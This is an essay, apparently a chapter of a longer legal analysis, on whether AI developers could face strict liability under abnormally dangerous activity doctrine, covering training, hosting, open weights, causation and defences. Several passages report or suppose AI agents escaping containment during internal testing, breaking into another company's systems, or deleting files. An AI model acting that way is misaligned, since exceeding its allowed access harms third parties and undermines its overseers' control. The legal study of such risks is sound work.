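Under section 519 of the Second Restatement, strict liability falls on "one who carries on" an abnormally dangerous activity. A plaintiff suing an AI developer therefore has to name the activity and show that the developer carried it on. "Developing AI" is too vague, since several companies may have worked on a model before it hurts anyone.

Weil prefers to define the activity broadly, as training and deploying advanced AI systems with poorly understood capabilities and goals (*Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Noema). In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Daniel Filan asked him about a model that one company trains, another fine-tunes and a third deploys. Weil answered that a court would have to work out which of those steps were abnormally dangerous and who took them. Those companies would be strictly liable, and the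 others would be liable only for negligence.

That sorting matters because courts usually hold people strictly liable for using or keeping dangerous things, but not for making or selling them.

### The gun on the belt buckle

In July 1982 an inmate shot Irving Burkett in the head during an escape from an Oregon jail. The gun was a .22 smaller than a derringer, designed to be worn as an ornament on a belt buckle. Burkett sued two manufacturers. A federal judge dismissed his products liability and negligence claims, so he argued instead that designing, making and marketing such guns was abnormally dangerous. He listed all six factors of the Second Restatement in his new complaint. The judge asked the state's highest court whether Oregon law allowed the claim.

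In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985), Justice Jones of the Oregon Supreme Court wrote that for an activity to be abnormally dangerous, the danger must lie in the activity itself. Using a small concealable handgun might arguably qualify, but making and selling one did not, because the danger came from what somebody did with the gun afterwards. Oregon's earlier decisions had concerned burning fields, spraying herbicide from the air, storing natural gas and blasting with dynamite, all of which can hurt the neighbours directly. Jones thought that making a manufacturer pay merely because its product, though without defects, is dangerous to use would amount to enterprise liability, the theory that a business should bear whatever losses its products cause. Oregon had already rejected that theory as a sufficient reason for strict liability.

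Jones also quoted John Minor Wisdom, a federal appeals judge who had decided a similar case earlier that year. Wisdom pointed to a comment on section 519 about harm to "those in the vicinity". Storing dynamite in a city endangers the people nearby, but a gun dealer's sale injures nobody until another person acts. Wisdom's court had just reversed the only reported decision in favor of plaintiffs like Burkett.

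Comment g to section 20 of the Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, likewise attributes the danger of guns to "their improper use" and not to their sale.

The distinction also applies outside cases involving guns or criminals. Monsanto made PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, and sold them to Westinghouse, whose waste reached the sewers of Bloomington, Indiana. The city demanded $80 million from Monsanto, according to *City of Bloomington Indiana v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation*. According to ELR's summary, *Bloomington, City of v. Westinghouse Elec. Corp* (1989), the Seventh Circuit rejected the city's claim for abnormally dangerous activity because Westinghouse, not Monsanto, had discharged the chemicals. This may be a worse precedent for AI plaintiffs than *Burkett*, because PCBs are toxic whoever holds them and Westinghouse was not using them as a weapon.

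Manufacturers can still be strictly liable for their own dangerous activities. Lockheed and Reaction Motors built engines for sale, and courts treated the companies' tests of those engines as ultrahazardous. A manufacturer escapes strict liability when someone else carries on the dangerous activity. Jones noted that Burkett had not claimed that making and marketing guns was dangerous apart from their later use. Someone suing an AI developer could claim that some of the developer's work is dangerous apart from how the AI is later used.

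### Training the model and running it in-house

Training is the least common of the candidate activities, but it is the furthest removed from most injuries. If a criminal uses a model two years after its first stage of training, a judge who follows *Burkett* would compare that training to making a gun. A plaintiff who names training as the activity therefore has a good argument that it is not in common usage but a poor argument that it is itself dangerous.

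Ramakrishnan warns that developers create a risk of misuse when they fail to protect a model's weights from insiders, outside attackers and hostile governments. Stolen weights are closer to a stolen gun than to stored explosives, whose keeper is strictly liable if they go off, because explosives can go off by themselves and weights do nothing until someone runs them. On stolen guns, Ramakrishnan quotes *Bridges v. Parrish*, a 2013 decision in which North Carolina's supreme court said that possessing a legal but dangerous object "does not create automatic liability" when somebody else takes it and commits a crime with it. The victim could still sue the developer for guarding the weights carelessly.

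Later training is different if the model is acting as an agent. If an agent gets onto the internet during a reinforcement-learning run, the developer is operating it at the time, just as it would be in a safety test. A court should give more weight to what the agent could access than to whether the engineers called the exercise training or testing.

When a developer uses a model internally, it chooses the tasks, supplies the computers, decides what the model can connect to, and can shut it down. There is no buyer whose later conduct could count as the real danger, so *Burkett* is no obstacle to a claim over internal testing. An earlier Oregon decision, *McLane v. Northwest Natural Gas Company*, supports the plaintiff because it bases strict liability on "intentional behavior in exposing the community to the abnormal risk". The gas company had stored something dangerous on its own premises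 for its own business. A developer that tests agents that attack networks on connected machines is in much the same position, if the plaintiff can show that the risk is abnormal.

"Internal use" is too broad a name for the activity. Ramakrishnan explains that developers run their models internally mainly to speed up and automate AI research, but also to test and monitor other models, and that they might have models trade on financial markets, now or in the future. Most of this work has little in common with rocket testing. A plaintiff would do better to describe the activity as running agents that can break into other people's systems. She should not add "without adequate isolation", because that would describe a failure of care.

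The description should also cover organisations that run models without building them. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain agents in the weeks before August 24, 2026. The UK institute is a government body that tests other organisations' models. Defining the dangerous activity as developing a frontier model would exclude such a tester even when it runs the same agents as the developer, whereas defining it as running the agents would cover both.

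### Does a hosting company use the model or supply it?

A hosted model is harder to classify because the customer chooses the task, but every copy stays on the developer's servers. The reasoning in the gun cases depends on the maker having given up the gun. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts typically refuse strict liability once a dangerous object has been sold or has otherwise left the manufacturer's "control and possession". Freedom Arms, for example, could do nothing about its gun once the jail escape had started. The developer of a hosted model sells access but keeps control and possession of the model, so it can cut a customer off in the middle of an attack.

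The developer would reply that controlling a machine is different from carrying on the activity a customer uses it for. A car-hire company owns its cars and can refuse dangerous drivers, but we don't usually say the company is driving.

A plaintiff could answer by pointing to the contractors who damaged Ann Spano's garage. They were working on a client's tunnel, but they did the blasting, not the client. A contractor whose client lied about who owned the land would still be the one blasting there, although a court might excuse the contractor because of the client's fraud. On this view, a developer whose agent carries out a customer's instructions is doing the work itself.

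Which comparison is better depends on what the developer's computers do. The hosted-model case could happen in at least three ways:

- The attacker asks questions about the hospital's software, receives answers and carries out the attack himself. The developer has supplied information, and the attacker is the only person using it to break in.
- The model chooses each command, but a program on the attacker's own computer executes it and sends back the result. The developer's servers do the planning, and the attacker's machine makes the connection to the hospital.
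- The developer provides a complete agent with its own browser and command line. The attacker states a goal, and the developer's servers connect to the hospital and carry out every step.

The developer looks most like a user when it provides the complete agent, and a court could reasonably treat it as one. If its model only answers questions, the developer looks like a supplier. I expect courts to disagree about cases where the model plans the attack and the attacker's computer carries it out.

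Distinguishing between the last two arrangements would also give developers a questionable incentive to move the browser and command line onto customers' machines. A developer that did so could strengthen its claim to be a mere supplier while seeing less of what its model was doing.

Treating hosting as use would also shift liability between companies. Some businesses run other developers' open-weight models for paying customers. They would be carrying on the activity even though they did not train the models, and the original developers would be the suppliers. A company that only rents out computers is further removed from the activity, because its customer installs and runs the model.

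### Published weights and altered copies

With open weights, the person running the copy controls it when the harm occurs. The developer cannot monitor the copies or keep their safeguards in place. This makes publication more dangerous, but it also brings the case closer to *Burkett*, because it shows how completely the developer has given up control.

A developer that hosts its model and screens every request might be strictly liable as a user, while one that publishes the same model to everyone, including criminals, might be exempt as a supplier. If courts made this distinction, they would give developers a reason to publish their models instead of hosting them.

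The argument that some models are too dangerous to publish at all fits better in negligence than in strict liability, because in negligence the plaintiff can say that a reasonable developer would have kept the weights private. A plaintiff seeking strict liability could argue that publication is dangerous in itself because nobody can reverse it and anyone can get the file, whereas a gun shop can turn a customer away. But Burkett's claim failed even though the belt-buckle gun was on sale to the general public.

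Strict liability for users would matter when the user was careful. Suppose a security firm downloads a model to probe a client's network, and the agent enters a hospital's systems despite the firm's sensible precautions. The firm chose the task and ran the agent, so its position resembles Lockheed's. Strict liability adds nothing against the stranger in the open-weights case, who is already liable for attacking the hospital deliberately.

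Modification can put still more people between the developer and the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. That seems right, since the university altered the model and put it to use.

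Responsibility is harder to assign when the original model already had the dangerous ability. A hobbyist might remove the safeguards from a published model that can already attack networks, then post the altered copy online. If a third person uses that copy against a hospital, the developer and the hobbyist both contributed to the attack, but neither ran it, so *Burkett* would protect them both from strict liability. The families could sue either for negligence, but they would have to show what that defendant should have done differently.

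### Covering only the most dangerous abilities

Ramakrishnan gives two examples to show why a rule covering every harm from a model would be too broad. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay in either case just for releasing the model.

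A narrower proposal, attributed to Weil and Henson, would limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, meaning those that make releasing the model an abnormally dangerous activity. Designing or making a new pathogen without human help would count, but sending email would not. The injury would have to result from the dangerous capability. Negligence law would still cover most injuries from AI, including harm from bad advice about a medicine given by a model that could also design pathogens.

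This proposal answers the complaint about email, but supplying a model is still not the same as using it. Ramakrishnan therefore cites the gun cases against the proposal, while accepting that a legislature could override them.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that anyone can draw a line between abnormally dangerous abilities and others. Suppose a model can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, killing thousands of people or doing billions of dollars of damage, and a court calls that ability abnormally dangerous. The court must then decide whether finding weaknesses in complex code also qualifies, and whether finding them in simple code does. Ramakrishnan sees no deep difference in kind between these abilities. Each is less risky than the one before, and a developer needs a stronger justification for releasing a model with a riskier one. He thinks courts weigh risk against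 justification more openly under negligence law than under strict liability.

One reply is that courts already draw lines between activities that differ only in degree. Washington's supreme court imposed strict liability for hauling thousands of gallons of petrol without setting a minimum quantity. Judges can decide the clear cases first and leave borderline ones for later, though developers would have to make expensive decisions before the law was settled.

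A judge could also look at what the model did in the case at hand. The rule would cover a model that broke into the hospital's network and moved from machine to machine without help, but not one that only pointed out a flaw that an attacker then exploited. This test is more practical than ranking abilities in the abstract, but attackers can get around it by writing an ordinary program that asks a model for weaknesses and tries each one automatically. The program and model together might do as much damage as an attacking agent, although the model had only read code.

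Ramakrishnan is right that the line depends on judgments about risk, but the same is true of every abnormally dangerous activity. Strict liability differs from negligence because, once a judge has classified blasting as abnormally dangerous, the court does not ask whether a particular blast was worth the risk. His criticism is stronger in states that follow the Second Restatement, where the judge may weigh an activity's value to the community when classifying it. It is strongest for abilities that help both attackers and defenders. A hospital can use a model that finds flaws in complex code to repair its systems before an attacker gets in, while dynamite offers Spano no comparable protection.

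### Computing power, capability or harm

A statute or, less easily, a court could define the covered activity more precisely. The main possible criteria are the computing power used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, and the severity of the harm. Each would determine which models or accidents count, but not whether the developer was carrying on the activity when the harm occurred.

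Computing power is the easiest test to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of training. But reaching the same ability takes fewer operations each year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 percent a year, though he is writing about regulation, not strict liability. If that means a fourfold gain, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ two years later. A limit fixed at 10²⁶ would then miss new models with that ability, while covering large models that were no longer remarkable. Ball adds that when developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, many existing limits failed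 to cover the resulting models, though those models were plainly at the frontier.

Distilled models are a particular problem for a threshold based on computing power. In distillation, someone trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which can transfer much of its ability using a small fraction of the computing power. The larger model's developer need not have published its weights or agreed to the distillation. The threshold would exclude the smaller model unless the law also counted the computing power used to train the larger one.

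A limit based on measured capability could include the smaller model, provided that somebody tested it, and would be more closely tied to the danger the law is meant to address. But test results depend on the tools available to the model and on whether its safeguards are switched on. A hosted model tested without safeguards may qualify because of abilities that its customers almost never reach, while an open-weight model tested with safeguards may appear harmless until somebody removes them. A capability test is also weak evidence of whether a model will follow instructions, and a less capable agent that exceeds its limits might do more damage than a very capable one that stays within them.

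According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' potentially dangerous capabilities increase. This avoids a sharp cut-off for insurance, but strict liability would still need one because it either applies or does not.

Defining the covered activity by the severity of harm would remove the need to examine the model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which a law might define by the money lost, the kind of technical failure or the type of threat. A monetary threshold would focus on the disasters that worry people most, and it could cover a cheap model as easily as an expensive one. But it would depart from the common law, under which someone who uses explosives is liable for a cracked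 wall as well as a ruined street. It would also make liability depend on luck, because the same attack might kill three patients at a hospital with good backup systems and 100 at one without them.

Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers alter their models almost weekly. If liability followed the same approach, it would cover unreleased models as well as released ones. But it would also cover a large developer's harmless products and omit a small laboratory with a dangerous distilled model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill, combines thresholds for computing power, capability and severity of harm, and covers developers whose models others later fine-tune or distil.

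| Boundary | Internal-testing case | Hosted-model case | Open-weights case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Covered if the models exceeded the limit | Covered if the model exceeded the limit | Original model probably covered; a distilled copy probably not |
| Measured capability | Probably covered: the agents broke into another company | Depends on whether the tests leave safeguards on | Covered if the tests remove safeguards |
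| Severity of harm | Probably not covered: modest known losses | Depends on the number of deaths | Depends on the number of deaths |
| Company | Covered | Covered | Large developer covered; small laboratory probably not |

A high threshold for harm would thus probably exclude internal testing, the case in which the developer is most clearly the user. A legislature concerned only with catastrophes might accept that result, but it would give up strict liability where existing doctrine best supports it.

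The open-weights case is even harder for the families if the stranger uses a distilled copy. They would have to prove that the copy's ability to attack the hospital came from the original developer's model rather than the smaller laboratory's own training. Even if they proved this, a court that followed *Burkett* would regard both companies as suppliers.

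## Misuse by others and the kinds of harm covered

A company that carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that made the activity dangerous, and the harm must normally be physical. The company may escape liability if someone else's act led to the harm. The plaintiff must also prove that the activity caused the harm, which is difficult when several AI models could have given an attacker the same help.

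### Frightened mink

In May 1951 a logging company began blasting a road along a mountainside near North Bend, Washington, while the mink on a ranch two and a quarter miles away were giving birth. According to the Washington Supreme Court's *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954), the explosions rattled the cages, and many of the frightened mothers killed their kittens. The ranch manager estimated that 35 or 40 kittens had died by the time he told the company. The company cut its usual charge from 19 or 20 sticks to 14 but kept blasting, because stopping for several weeks would have disrupted its logging and its mill.

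The trial judge held the company strictly liable for the kittens that died after it learned of the problem, and awarded the ranch's owner, B. W. Foster, $1,953.68. The supreme court reversed. Washington already held blasters strictly liable for shaking a neighbour's property as well as for throwing rocks onto it. But the court held that scaring mink at that distance was not one of the risks that made blasting ultrahazardous, and blamed the loss on "the exceedingly nervous disposition of mink". The manager testified that the blasts twice broke windows, though the company's expert thought this impossible. If Foster had sued over the windows and proved that the blasts broke them, he would probably have won.

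The court found this limit in the First Restatement, and the Second keeps it in section 519(2), which Boston reproduces. Section 29 of the Third, as quoted in Open Casebook, limits liability in both negligence and strict liability cases to harm from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". For blasting, those are the risks that led courts to make blasters strictly liable.

Strict liability does not extend to a harm just because the defendant knew of the risk, although the trial judge in Foster's case thought it did. Suppose a court has classified a model as abnormally dangerous because it can attack computer networks, and the developer learns that the model often recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. A patient later injured by following that advice would have a strong claim in negligence but none in strict liability.

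### Which harms from AI belong to the danger

With AI, the answer depends on why the court called the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability by pointing to models that could help someone develop a bioweapon or cripple critical infrastructure. A judge who accepted that argument would hold developers strictly liable for an epidemic that began with a pathogen a model designed, or for a mass cyberattack that it carried out. The judge would not apply strict liability to a death from a wrong diagnosis, or to a false accusation that ruined someone's career. Those harms are serious, but they are not the reason for comparing the model to dynamite. (Henson's hospital software would be different, because biased selection of patients is the very danger she describes.)

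A strict liability rule limited to attacks and pathogens would therefore not help many of the people now suing over AI models. Ramakrishnan describes a series of suits in which families allege that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged a relative to commit suicide, including one by the estate of a teenager, Adam Raine. These families would still have to rely on negligence or products liability. He also imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a model that he is researching AI liability, discusses how models might answer depressed users, and later uses information from the conversation to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would or should hold the developer strictly liable. The limited rule would not cover that case either.

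Lawyers can still argue about how broadly to describe a harm. If the danger of an agent that attacks networks is described as death or injury, the wrong diagnosis qualifies again, but if it is described as an attack through the particular flaw that let this agent into this hospital, hardly anything else does. The court in *Foster* chose a description between these extremes, based on how a blast reaches its victims, through flying debris or through shaking ground and air. A comparable description for these agents would be injury from the loss of computer systems on which people depend. It covers patients who die because monitors stop working, but not a patient at another hospital who reads about the attack and cancels an operation.

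A computer could be unusually fragile, like the mink in *Foster*. An agent might only scan a hospital's network to see which machines respond, as other software constantly does to internet-connected computers, and an obsolete machine might crash. A court following *Foster* would attribute the crash to the machine's fragility, not to the danger of the agent.

### The coding tutor and the email tool

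Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability for all misuse with two convincing examples, a coding tutor whose pupil robs a cryptocurrency wallet and an email tool that spreads malicious software. Even in negligence, courts are wary of holding sellers liable for what their customers do. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment in the Third Restatement that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers hold valid driving licences. The two examples also test a rule that would limit strict liability to certain kinds of harm.

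The email tool does not defeat the narrower rule, even though malicious software on thousands of computers is a mass cyberattack, one of the harms that could lead a court to classify a model as abnormally dangerous. Liability under that rule also depends on how the harm came about. If the model only sent the emails, the ability that made it dangerous played no part, just as the explosives play no part when a dynamite truck runs over a pedestrian without exploding.

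The tutor example is harder to dismiss. One of the main fears about frontier models is that they will coach a novice through making a biological weapon, and there too the model only teaches while a person does the harm. If a court excluded all teaching, it would exclude that danger as well. It would instead have to separate general skills, such as programming, from specific help with a weapon or an attack. A programming course that gradually turned into instruction on breaking into databases would fall between the two. The example doesn't defeat the narrower rule, but it shows that the developer of any model that teaches well would have trouble predicting when the rule applied.

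The owner of the cryptocurrency wallet has a simpler problem, which is that he lost only money.

### Lost money, power cuts and stolen data

Neither the Second Restatement's rule nor the Third's, which is limited to physical harm, covers pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from an injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. Courts also restrict recovery for it in negligence. Ramakrishnan notes that this restriction might complicate a claim by a bank customer whose money a newly trained hacker stole.

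Suppose an AI agent shuts down a region's electricity for a day. A patient at home dies when her breathing machine stops, and a pharmacy's refrigerated vaccines spoil. A factory with undamaged machines loses a day's production, and thousands of shops lose a day's sales. Only the patient and the pharmacy have suffered physical harm, though the factory and the shops may have lost far more money. If strict liability covered only physical harm, it would make the developer pay for the death and the vaccines but not for the lost production and sales.

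Stealing data is less clearly physical damage, even if the secret is valuable, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original intact. Disabling a computer comes closer, because a computer that will not start is as useless to its owner as one with a burnt circuit.

The type of loss matters most in the internal-testing case. The kind-of-harm limit does not bar Hugging Face's claim, because breaking into other people's systems is what makes such agents dangerous. The developer might argue that the agents' own choices broke the chain of causation. Utah's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.*, holding that the mother mink's intervention had broken the chain. The Washington Supreme Court described *Madsen* as very like Foster's case. But under the Second Restatement, according to vLex, a defendant remains liable when an animal brings about the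 harm, and it would be strange if the behaviour that made an activity dangerous also excused the company that carried it on. California's AB 316 rules out the argument in that state.

Hugging Face would still have to show physical harm. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, described the compromised data reported by late July as fairly benign because it consisted of answers to a test of hacking ability. The company's best argument is that it had to rebuild machines, much as the switching line had to decontaminate the railway yard at Blue Island. But the yard contained a toxic chemical, whereas nobody has reported damage to the computers themselves.

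Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, accepts that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not financial loss and data theft, but suggests that courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm. Covering those attacks would be a small extension, but to help Hugging Face, a court would have to apply the rule to intrusions that cause no injury or property damage.

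The table assumes that a court has classified a model as abnormally dangerous because it can attack networks and design pathogens.

| What happens | Is it the kind of harm that made the model dangerous? | Is it physical harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that the model designed kills people | Yes | Yes |
| The model attacks a hospital network and patients die | Yes | Yes |
| The model breaks into a company and copies its data | Yes | Probably not |
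| A power cut after an attack stops a factory's production | Yes | No |
| The model gives a wrong diagnosis and the patient dies | No | Yes |
| The model falsely accuses someone of a crime | No | No |

### Thieves at an explosives store

The harm in both hospital cases is physical, but a criminal caused it. Lawyers call another person's act a superseding cause if it relieves the defendant of liability. Under Section 522 of the Second Restatement, negligent and reckless acts do not relieve the defendant, even if they were unexpected, but the section leaves open whether deliberate acts do.

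In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies that leased and ran an explosives storage site strictly liable for a blast that intruders had set off deliberately. On December 7, 1973, four young men broke into the site north of Anchorage, set a charge and fled, apparently to hide their theft of explosives a day or two earlier. About 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up, damaging buildings two miles away and some even farther. Justice Matthews wrote the opinion.

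Matthews asked whether the thieves' act was "highly extraordinary" in retrospect. He thought it was not, because thieves sometimes destroy a building to cover up a theft, and the companies knew that intruders had broken into their stores at least six times before. Since the result was an explosion at the store, which is the danger that storing explosives creates, Matthews saw no reason to require that the companies could have foreseen "the precise details of the intervening cause".

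English judges have been more willing to excuse a defendant when a stranger caused the harm. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody deliberately blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock on a lower floor. The Privy Council held that the building's occupier was not liable. In *Perry v Kendricks Transport* (1956), the Court of Appeal excused a coach company after a boy threw a lighted match into the petrol tank of a disused coach and the explosion burned another boy. An English plaintiff can defeat this defence by showing that the defendant should have foreseen the stranger's act and guarded against it, but that amounts to proving fault. The property owners near Anchorage might have been able to prove this, given the six break-ins, but Alaska law did not require them to.

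Washington chose a different test in *Klein v. Pyrodyne*. The fireworks company blamed the accident on a defective shell, and the Supreme Court of Washington assumed for the sake of argument that the shell's manufacturer had been negligent. The company argued that any outside force beyond its control should end its liability, whereas under section 522 the manufacturer's negligence would not have mattered. The court rejected both positions and held that a third person's act relieves the defendant only if the act was "unforeseeable in relation to the extraordinary risk created by the activity". A defective shell was easy to foresee, so the company was liable. Unlike the English rule, Washington's test can make a defendant liable for acts that it could foresee but not control.

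*Klein* concerned negligence by a third person, but the court's wording is broad enough to cover crimes. Under either American decision, an AI developer would struggle to argue that criminal misuse was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan cites voluntary commitments from 2023 in which AI companies promised to test their models for misuse, including help with making weapons. Porcaro notes that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to compromise American government systems. A plaintiff could use this evidence to show that misuse was foreseeable, as the property owners in Alaska did with the six break-ins.

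However, Matthews had an easier starting point than a judge in an AI case would have. He thought "more than a century of judicial decisions" had settled the question of strict liability for explosives, so he did not have to decide whether the risk from burglars counted toward how dangerous the activity was. A judge in an AI case would have to consider criminal misuse at that earlier stage, and in the gun cases courts refused to apply strict liability at all because of the criminal's role.

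Under the Third Restatement, a court that decides whether "all actors" in section 20 includes criminals would in effect also decide whether the developer is strictly liable for their attacks. This is because section 34, which applies when another person's independent act also causes the harm, limits liability to harm from the risks that made the defendant's own conduct tortious, as section 29 does. If "all actors" includes criminals, the developer is not strictly liable for their attacks. If it excludes them, the developer cannot use the attacker's crime as a defence.

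*Yukon* would help the hospital families most if the state follows the Second Restatement and the attack ran on the developer's own servers. The developer would then still have possession of the agent when the attacker used it, just as the explosives in *Yukon* were still in the store when they were set off. Porcaro suggests that the hosting company and the user might be jointly and severally liable, which would let the families collect the full sum from either. If the attacker had no money or could not be found, the developer would have to pay all of it.

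The decision gives less support for strict liability once a copy of the model has left the developer. Suppose the Anchorage thieves had used the explosives they stole earlier to blow up a shop in another town. The explosion would not have happened where the explosives were stored, so Matthews's reasoning would not clearly have applied. Stolen weights resemble those explosives. Published weights are an even weaker case for strict liability, because the developer released them willingly and courts usually exempt suppliers. Negligence law fills part of the gap for stolen weights. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's supreme court held that an organisation possessing anthrax owed a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

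### Which model helped the attacker?

Even if the attacker's crime is no defence, the families must prove that the developer's model caused the deaths. Each family has to show that the patient would probably have lived if the hospital's systems had kept working, which may be hard for patients who were already gravely ill. They must also connect the attack to the model. In the hosted-model case, the developer's records may show what the model did. But the developer can still argue that the model's help made no difference, because the attacker would otherwise have used a competitor's model, published weights or a hacking manual.

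Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's activity. If they accepted the developer's argument that a competitor's model would have enabled the same attack, no developer would be liable once several had equally capable models, because each could point to the others. When two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned alone, American courts have generally avoided a similar result by treating each fire as a cause. The developer could reply that both fires burned, while the competitor's model went unused. But that difference seems to help the families, because only the developer's model was used to attack the hospital.

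The developer's argument is more convincing when its model only supplied information. If the attacker asked about a flaw already described in a public security notice, the model may have saved him only a few minutes of searching online. But a manual could not have replaced the model if he couldn't program and got in only because it planned every step. Expert witnesses would have to compare what he did with the model to what he could have done without it. As more models acquired the same abilities, plaintiffs would find it harder to show that he needed this one.

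In the open-weights case, the families may not know which model the stranger used. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax causation rules that would defeat a whole category of plaintiffs with plausible claims. His best-known example is the litigation over DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that later harmed some of their daughters. Many companies had made it, and the daughters often could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court allowed claims against manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

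Market-share liability fits AI models badly. Companies made the drug DES to the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a reasonable measure of its share of the harm. Published models differ in what they can do, and the number of downloads is a poor guide to how likely each one is to help an attacker. It would also be unclear whose share a distilled or altered copy belonged to.

Courts have also been lenient about causation when the defendant was clearly at fault. Ramakrishnan describes *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain chose not to try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard. Nobody had seen the man for more than five hours when the crew noticed he was missing, and there was no proof that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs might lose this leniency under strict liability, because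 they would no longer be proving that the developer had done anything wrong. Judges might then dismiss more claims for lack of causation, though he calls this speculative. A plaintiff can reduce this risk by also suing in negligence, as the switching line did in *Indiana Harbor Belt*. But proving that a developer was careless would not help the families show which of several models the stranger had used.

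The difficulty of proof also affects how developers release their models. Ramakrishnan argues that developers have a perverse incentive to publish weights, because victims will find it harder to trace an attack to a published model than to one the developer hosts and keeps records for. Under negligence, the risk that a jury will find publication careless weighs against this incentive. He thinks strict liability removes that deterrent, but it would do so only if it replaced negligence. If victims can bring both claims, careless publication may still expose the developer to punitive damages. If courts treat the publisher as a supplier, as the Oregon court treated the gun manufacturers in *Burkett*, negligence remains the victims' main claim and the deterrent remains.

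## Defences that would remain

A strictly liable developer cannot defend itself by proving that it took care, but it keeps several other defences. Some come from the law of abnormally dangerous activities, and others from contract law, the US Constitution and federal statutes. Most of them work better against the developer's customers than against bystanders.

### What the victim knew and did

Section 523 of the Second Restatement bars a claim by anyone who assumed the risk of harm from the activity. vLex's *Section 16.33 Assumption of Risk* (2016) quotes the drafters' example of a landowner who expressly agrees to blasting near his land, knowing how dangerous it is, and cannot recover if it goes wrong. A company that invited a developer to test AI agents by having them attack its network would be in much the same position, provided it understood what the agents could do.

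Assumption of risk applies only if the plaintiff actually understood and appreciated the danger. It is not enough that a reasonable person would have, according to a comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement Second of Torts 496A Assumption of Risk*. Everyone who runs a network knows that attacks happen, but knowing this is not the same as agreeing to be the target of a developer's experiment. Hugging Face did not agree to that in July 2026, and the patients in the hospital cases would not have agreed to it either.

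Assumption of risk is a stronger defence against businesses that work with the dangerous thing. Sykes, reviewing the economics of *Indiana Harbor Belt*, suggests that the court could more comfortably have dismissed the strict liability claim on the ground that the switching line had assumed the risk. The line's business was moving other companies' tank cars, and a deployer that builds its business on a frontier model has made a similar choice.

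Under section 524 of the Second Restatement, a plaintiff's carelessness is a defence only if the plaintiff "knowingly and unreasonably" ran the risk, as vLex's *Section 16.34 Comparative Fault* (2016) explains. A plaintiff who did so recovers nothing, but ordinary carelessness does not reduce the damages. Section 25 of the Third Restatement instead reduces the damages by the plaintiff's share of responsibility.

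Suppose an attack ruins $10 million of a hospital's equipment, and the hospital had neglected to fix a flaw in its software. If a jury assigned the hospital 30 percent of the responsibility, it would recover $7 million instead of $10 million under the Third Restatement.

| Rule | What the hospital did | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Second Restatement, section 524 | Carelessly failed to notice the danger | $10 million |
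| Second Restatement, section 524 | Knew of the danger and unreasonably ran the risk | Nothing |
| Third Restatement, section 25 | Was 30 percent responsible | $7 million |

Some states that follow the Second Restatement may reduce damages by a percentage anyway. vLex describes this as an open question in Missouri.

In the internal-testing case, the developer could use evidence of the other company's poor security in two ways. When the court decides whether the activity is abnormally dangerous, the developer could argue that care on both sides would have removed the risk, which could defeat the whole claim. If that argument fails, the evidence can still reduce the damages under section 25.

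The patients did nothing careless, so section 25 does not reduce their families' damages. But in some states each wrongdoer pays only its own share. A jury there might assign part of the responsibility to the hospital or the attacker, and the families could not collect that part from the developer.

### Passengers and people on the ground

Under the Third Restatement, strict liability also does not protect people who are hurt because they approached the activity for their own benefit. Simons quotes a 2005 draft of section 24, which applies to anyone who makes contact with or comes near the activity "for the purpose of securing some benefit". In one of the drafters' examples, a zoo is strictly liable if an escaped animal injures a neighbour, but a visitor injured at the zoo has to prove negligence. A landowner injured by blasting that he asked a contractor to do on his own land would also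 have to prove negligence.

Section 24 would probably have changed the result in *Klein v. Pyrodyne*, because the injured spectators had gone to enjoy the fireworks. It would be a second obstacle for families suing over suicides linked to chatbots, because the person who died was using the service.

These people can still sue in negligence, though that claim sometimes fails too. Simons gives the example of a passenger who accepts a flight in an experimental aircraft after a proper warning. A firm that tries out a prototype agent on its own machines, knowing it sometimes deletes files, might likewise have no claim at all.

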